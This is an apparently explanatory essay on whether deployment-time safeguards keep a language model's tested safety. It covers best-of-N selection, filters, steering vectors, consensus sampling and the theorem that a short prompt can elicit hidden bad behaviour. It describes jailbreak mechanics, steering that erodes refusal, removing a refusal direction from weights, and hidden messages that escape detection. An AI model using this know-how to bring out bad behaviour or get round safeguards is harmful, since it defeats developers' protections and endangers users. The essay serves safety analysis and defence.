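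These results show what suitable prompts could do in theory. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) cautions that a related proof, about vectors placed before the input, doesn't show that anyone could find such vectors in practice. A particular prompt may change a real model's behaviour very little, but unchanged weights don't prove that.

Steering vectors have no such limit on the ratio either, and it can be large. In tests by Li and colleagues, one vector raised Qwen2.5-14B's rate of harmful answers from 4% to 42%, so M was at least 10 on some of those requests.

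### When nobody knows which model is safe

The ratio test assumes that the frozen model rarely fails. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) weakens this assumption by using several models, only some of which need to be safe. It addresses failures that nobody can detect by reading an answer, such as a secret message hidden in ordinary text.

The algorithm picks a model at random, samples an answer, and looks up the probability that each model gives to that answer. It accepts the answer with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them, where s is the number of models the developer assumes are safe. With three models and s = 2, an answer that one model makes 1,000 times as likely as the other two has a 0.3% chance of being accepted. If the algorithm rejects R answers, it returns nothing.

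The probability of an unsafe answer is then at most R times the average for the s safest models, so R takes the place of M. The developer doesn't have to know which models are safe or what an unsafe answer looks like. But the guarantee is of little use if an attack works on all the models at once, as many jailbreaks do. Even harmless language models may assign such different probabilities to the same text that the system often returns nothing. The bound also applies to only one prompt at a time, so small leaks can add up over repeated requests.

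### What each method preserves

Selection, filtering and reweighting can't produce an answer that the frozen model never gives. This is a weak guarantee in practice, because only a rule in the sampling software, such as top-p, makes some answers impossible, and a new prompt or steering vector can change which tokens that rule removes. A program that blocks listed words, by contrast, keeps working if the prompt, steering vector or even the weights change, as long as no later step rewrites the answer.

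The M × p limit protects against rare failures only if the developer has good evidence about p. If people check 3,000 of the frozen model's answers and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that p is below about one in 1,000. With best-of-64, the limit is then 6.4%. Lowering it to one in 1,000 would require checking about 192,000 answers and finding no failures. Testing the complete system on 3,000 requests also means generating 192,000 answers, but people check only the 3,000 it returns. Checking all 192,000 has the advantage that the result still holds if the developer replaces the reward model.

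Refusal is harder to preserve, because models usually fail to refuse much more often than one time in a million. If a frozen model answers a harmful request 2% of the time, the upper limit for best-of-64 is 64 times that, or 128%, so the proof doesn't rule out the system answering every time. How often it does answer depends on the reward model, and safety hacking shows that a filter doesn't always help. A filter that replaces blocked answers with a fixed refusal can't make harmful answers more likely. A router that chooses between two models by looking only at the request can't be less safe on that request than the less safe model. For prompts and steering vectors, the evidence comes only from tests, which show that steering can weaken refusal even when the vector is unrelated to refusal.

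Other test results carry over in the same limited way. If a frozen model gives wrong answers 10% of the time, the deployed system's error rate is guaranteed to be at most 20% when M = 2, but there is no guarantee when M = 16. A test measures how a policy behaves on certain requests, and the policy depends on both the weights and the method. So a safety result applies to a particular combination of weights, prompt, steering vectors, sampling settings, selection rule and filters. Testing each part separately isn't enough, since one part can change how another behaves, as Ray found with gates.

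Most of these methods preserve useful abilities fairly well at moderate settings, as the small KL divergence of best-of-N suggests. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) derives that, at low strengths, doubling the steering strength roughly doubles the improvement in the intended behaviour but quadruples the loss in helpfulness. Weak steering can therefore be worthwhile even where strong steering is not.

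Unwanted abilities and knowledge also stay in the weights. Vyas and colleagues note that a model could store its entire training set and still meet their condition, because it restricts only the model's outputs. A classifier that keeps Claude Fable 5 from helping with exploit development doesn't remove the skill, which is available to users of Mythos 5. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the ratio condition and still enable users to copy a work word for word.

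Because the method leaves the weights unchanged, the operator can reverse its effects by switching it off and restoring the old prompt and sampling settings. The original test results then apply again.

### Can a prompt bring back any behaviour?

If an unwanted behaviour remains in the weights, a user might be able to bring it out. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, there is always a prompt that does this.

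They describe the model as a mixture of two components, one that behaves badly and one that behaves well. Before any prompt, the bad component has a small weight, α. A prompt changes the balance according to how typical its text is of each component:

new odds of bad component = old odds × (prompt's probability under bad component ÷ its probability under good component)

Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by exp(5), or about 148. After three sentences, the odds are about 3 to 1, and after four, about 485 to 1. Because the effect is exponential, making the behaviour rarer by reducing α by a factor of 1,000 adds only about 1.4 sentences to the prompt needed.

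Other defences also require this prompt to be longer, but they don't rule it out. Overcoming a system prompt takes extra text in proportion to the system prompt's length. Best-of-64 adds only about 0.8 sentences in the example, even if it selects answers using a perfect measure of behaviour. In a conversation, the user needs more text in total, because the model's well-behaved replies strengthen the good component.

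This is consistent with the limit of M = N for best-of-N, which compares two policies on the same prompt. An attacker looks for a prompt on which the frozen model itself often fails. If p is close to 1 on that prompt, even M = 1 gives no protection.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Any distribution can be divided into two parts, but the theorem requires the bad part to keep behaving badly after every possible prompt and to remain distinguishable from the good part, so that further text keeps changing the odds between them. A model that had learned to recover from bad text might not contain such a part. The result also covers only the next sentence, so it doesn't establish that a prompt could extract a long and accurate set of dangerous instructions.

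The proof also doesn't show that anyone could find such a prompt, because it uses the bad component itself, which attackers can't access directly. In experiments on Llama 2 13B chat, however, Wolf and colleagues found that an approximation of that component was enough to change the behaviour after about three sentences. A default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. These tests covered an older model and behaviours such as agreeableness, so they are weak evidence about serious harms in current models.

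The theorem applies to the model, not to the software around it. Word lists and spending caps enforced by a program therefore still hold, although an attacker may be able to fool a learned classifier. Limits on prompt length could also protect a model in theory, but they are a weaker reply to the theorem because they would fail if an attack needed only three sentences.

Wolf and colleagues' 2024 paper proposes steering as another defence. If a vector separates the model's representations of good and bad answers by a clear margin, the odds of a good answer grow exponentially with the steering strength. For example, a model that gives good answers 25% of the time could reach 99%. For any given attack, strong enough steering then makes a good answer likely.

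The developer has to choose the steering strength before seeing the attack, and a stronger attack could overcome it. Increasing the strength makes the model less helpful. The separation between harmful and harmless activations also has to hold for the attacker's requests, but Goyal and Daumé found that some disguised harmful requests produce activations close to those of harmless ones. Steering with a fixed-strength vector may therefore make attacks harder, but it doesn't guarantee that all of them will fail.

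### Who can remove the method?

Users may be able to switch off a safeguard even if they can't defeat it. The operator of a hosted system can remove any deployment-time method, deliberately or through a software error. Ordinary users of a hosted chatbot usually can't remove these methods, but users with access to the configuration may be able to, as with the instruction about goblins in Codex. A company can reduce this risk by keeping its filters on its own servers and letting customers change only their own prompts.

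Anyone who downloads open weights can run them without the developer's system prompt, steering vectors, selection step or filters. Some users will, so a developer who releases weights should test them without these protections. Only changes to the weights come with the download, and users can alter those too.

### Is retraining safer?

The effects of retraining don't depend on other software, so a safety behaviour learned in training still works when the system prompt is missing. It also requires no extra computation per request. Training can also make models much better at resisting attacks, as Guo and colleagues showed with GPT-5-Mini.

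However, retraining often leaves unwanted capabilities in place too. Glass and colleagues made five models stop refusing almost entirely by removing one direction from their weights, so training had taught the models to refuse without making them unable to comply. The theorem about prompts also applies to any retrained model in which the bad component keeps some weight. Wolf and colleagues also found hints that training with human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish from good behaviour, which could shorten the prompt needed to bring it out. They leave this as a conjecture.

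Retraining can also damage safety, but avoiding it doesn't avoid the risk. When Cao and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuning on insecure code and steering with the resulting vector both led to harmful answers on many unrelated subjects. Steering produced more of them than fine-tuning in eight of 16 categories, and its harmful answers contained fewer irrelevant traces of code. This doesn't show that steering is generally worse, because the vector came from a deliberately harmful dataset and the result depends on the steering strength they chose.

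Retraining doesn't give a better limit on M either. Retraining with a KL penalty would ideally produce the tilted distribution, for which M can be enormous, and real training may not reach that ideal. The developer therefore has to test the new weights afresh. With best-of-N, by contrast, an earlier result about rare failures still holds once the failure rate is multiplied by N.

Developers can also combine the two approaches, using training to make failures rarer and a method with a small M to keep them rare. If the frozen model fails once in 10,000 answers, best-of-64 could raise the failure rate to 0.64%. If retraining first reduces failures to one in a million, best-of-64 can't raise the rate above 0.0064%.
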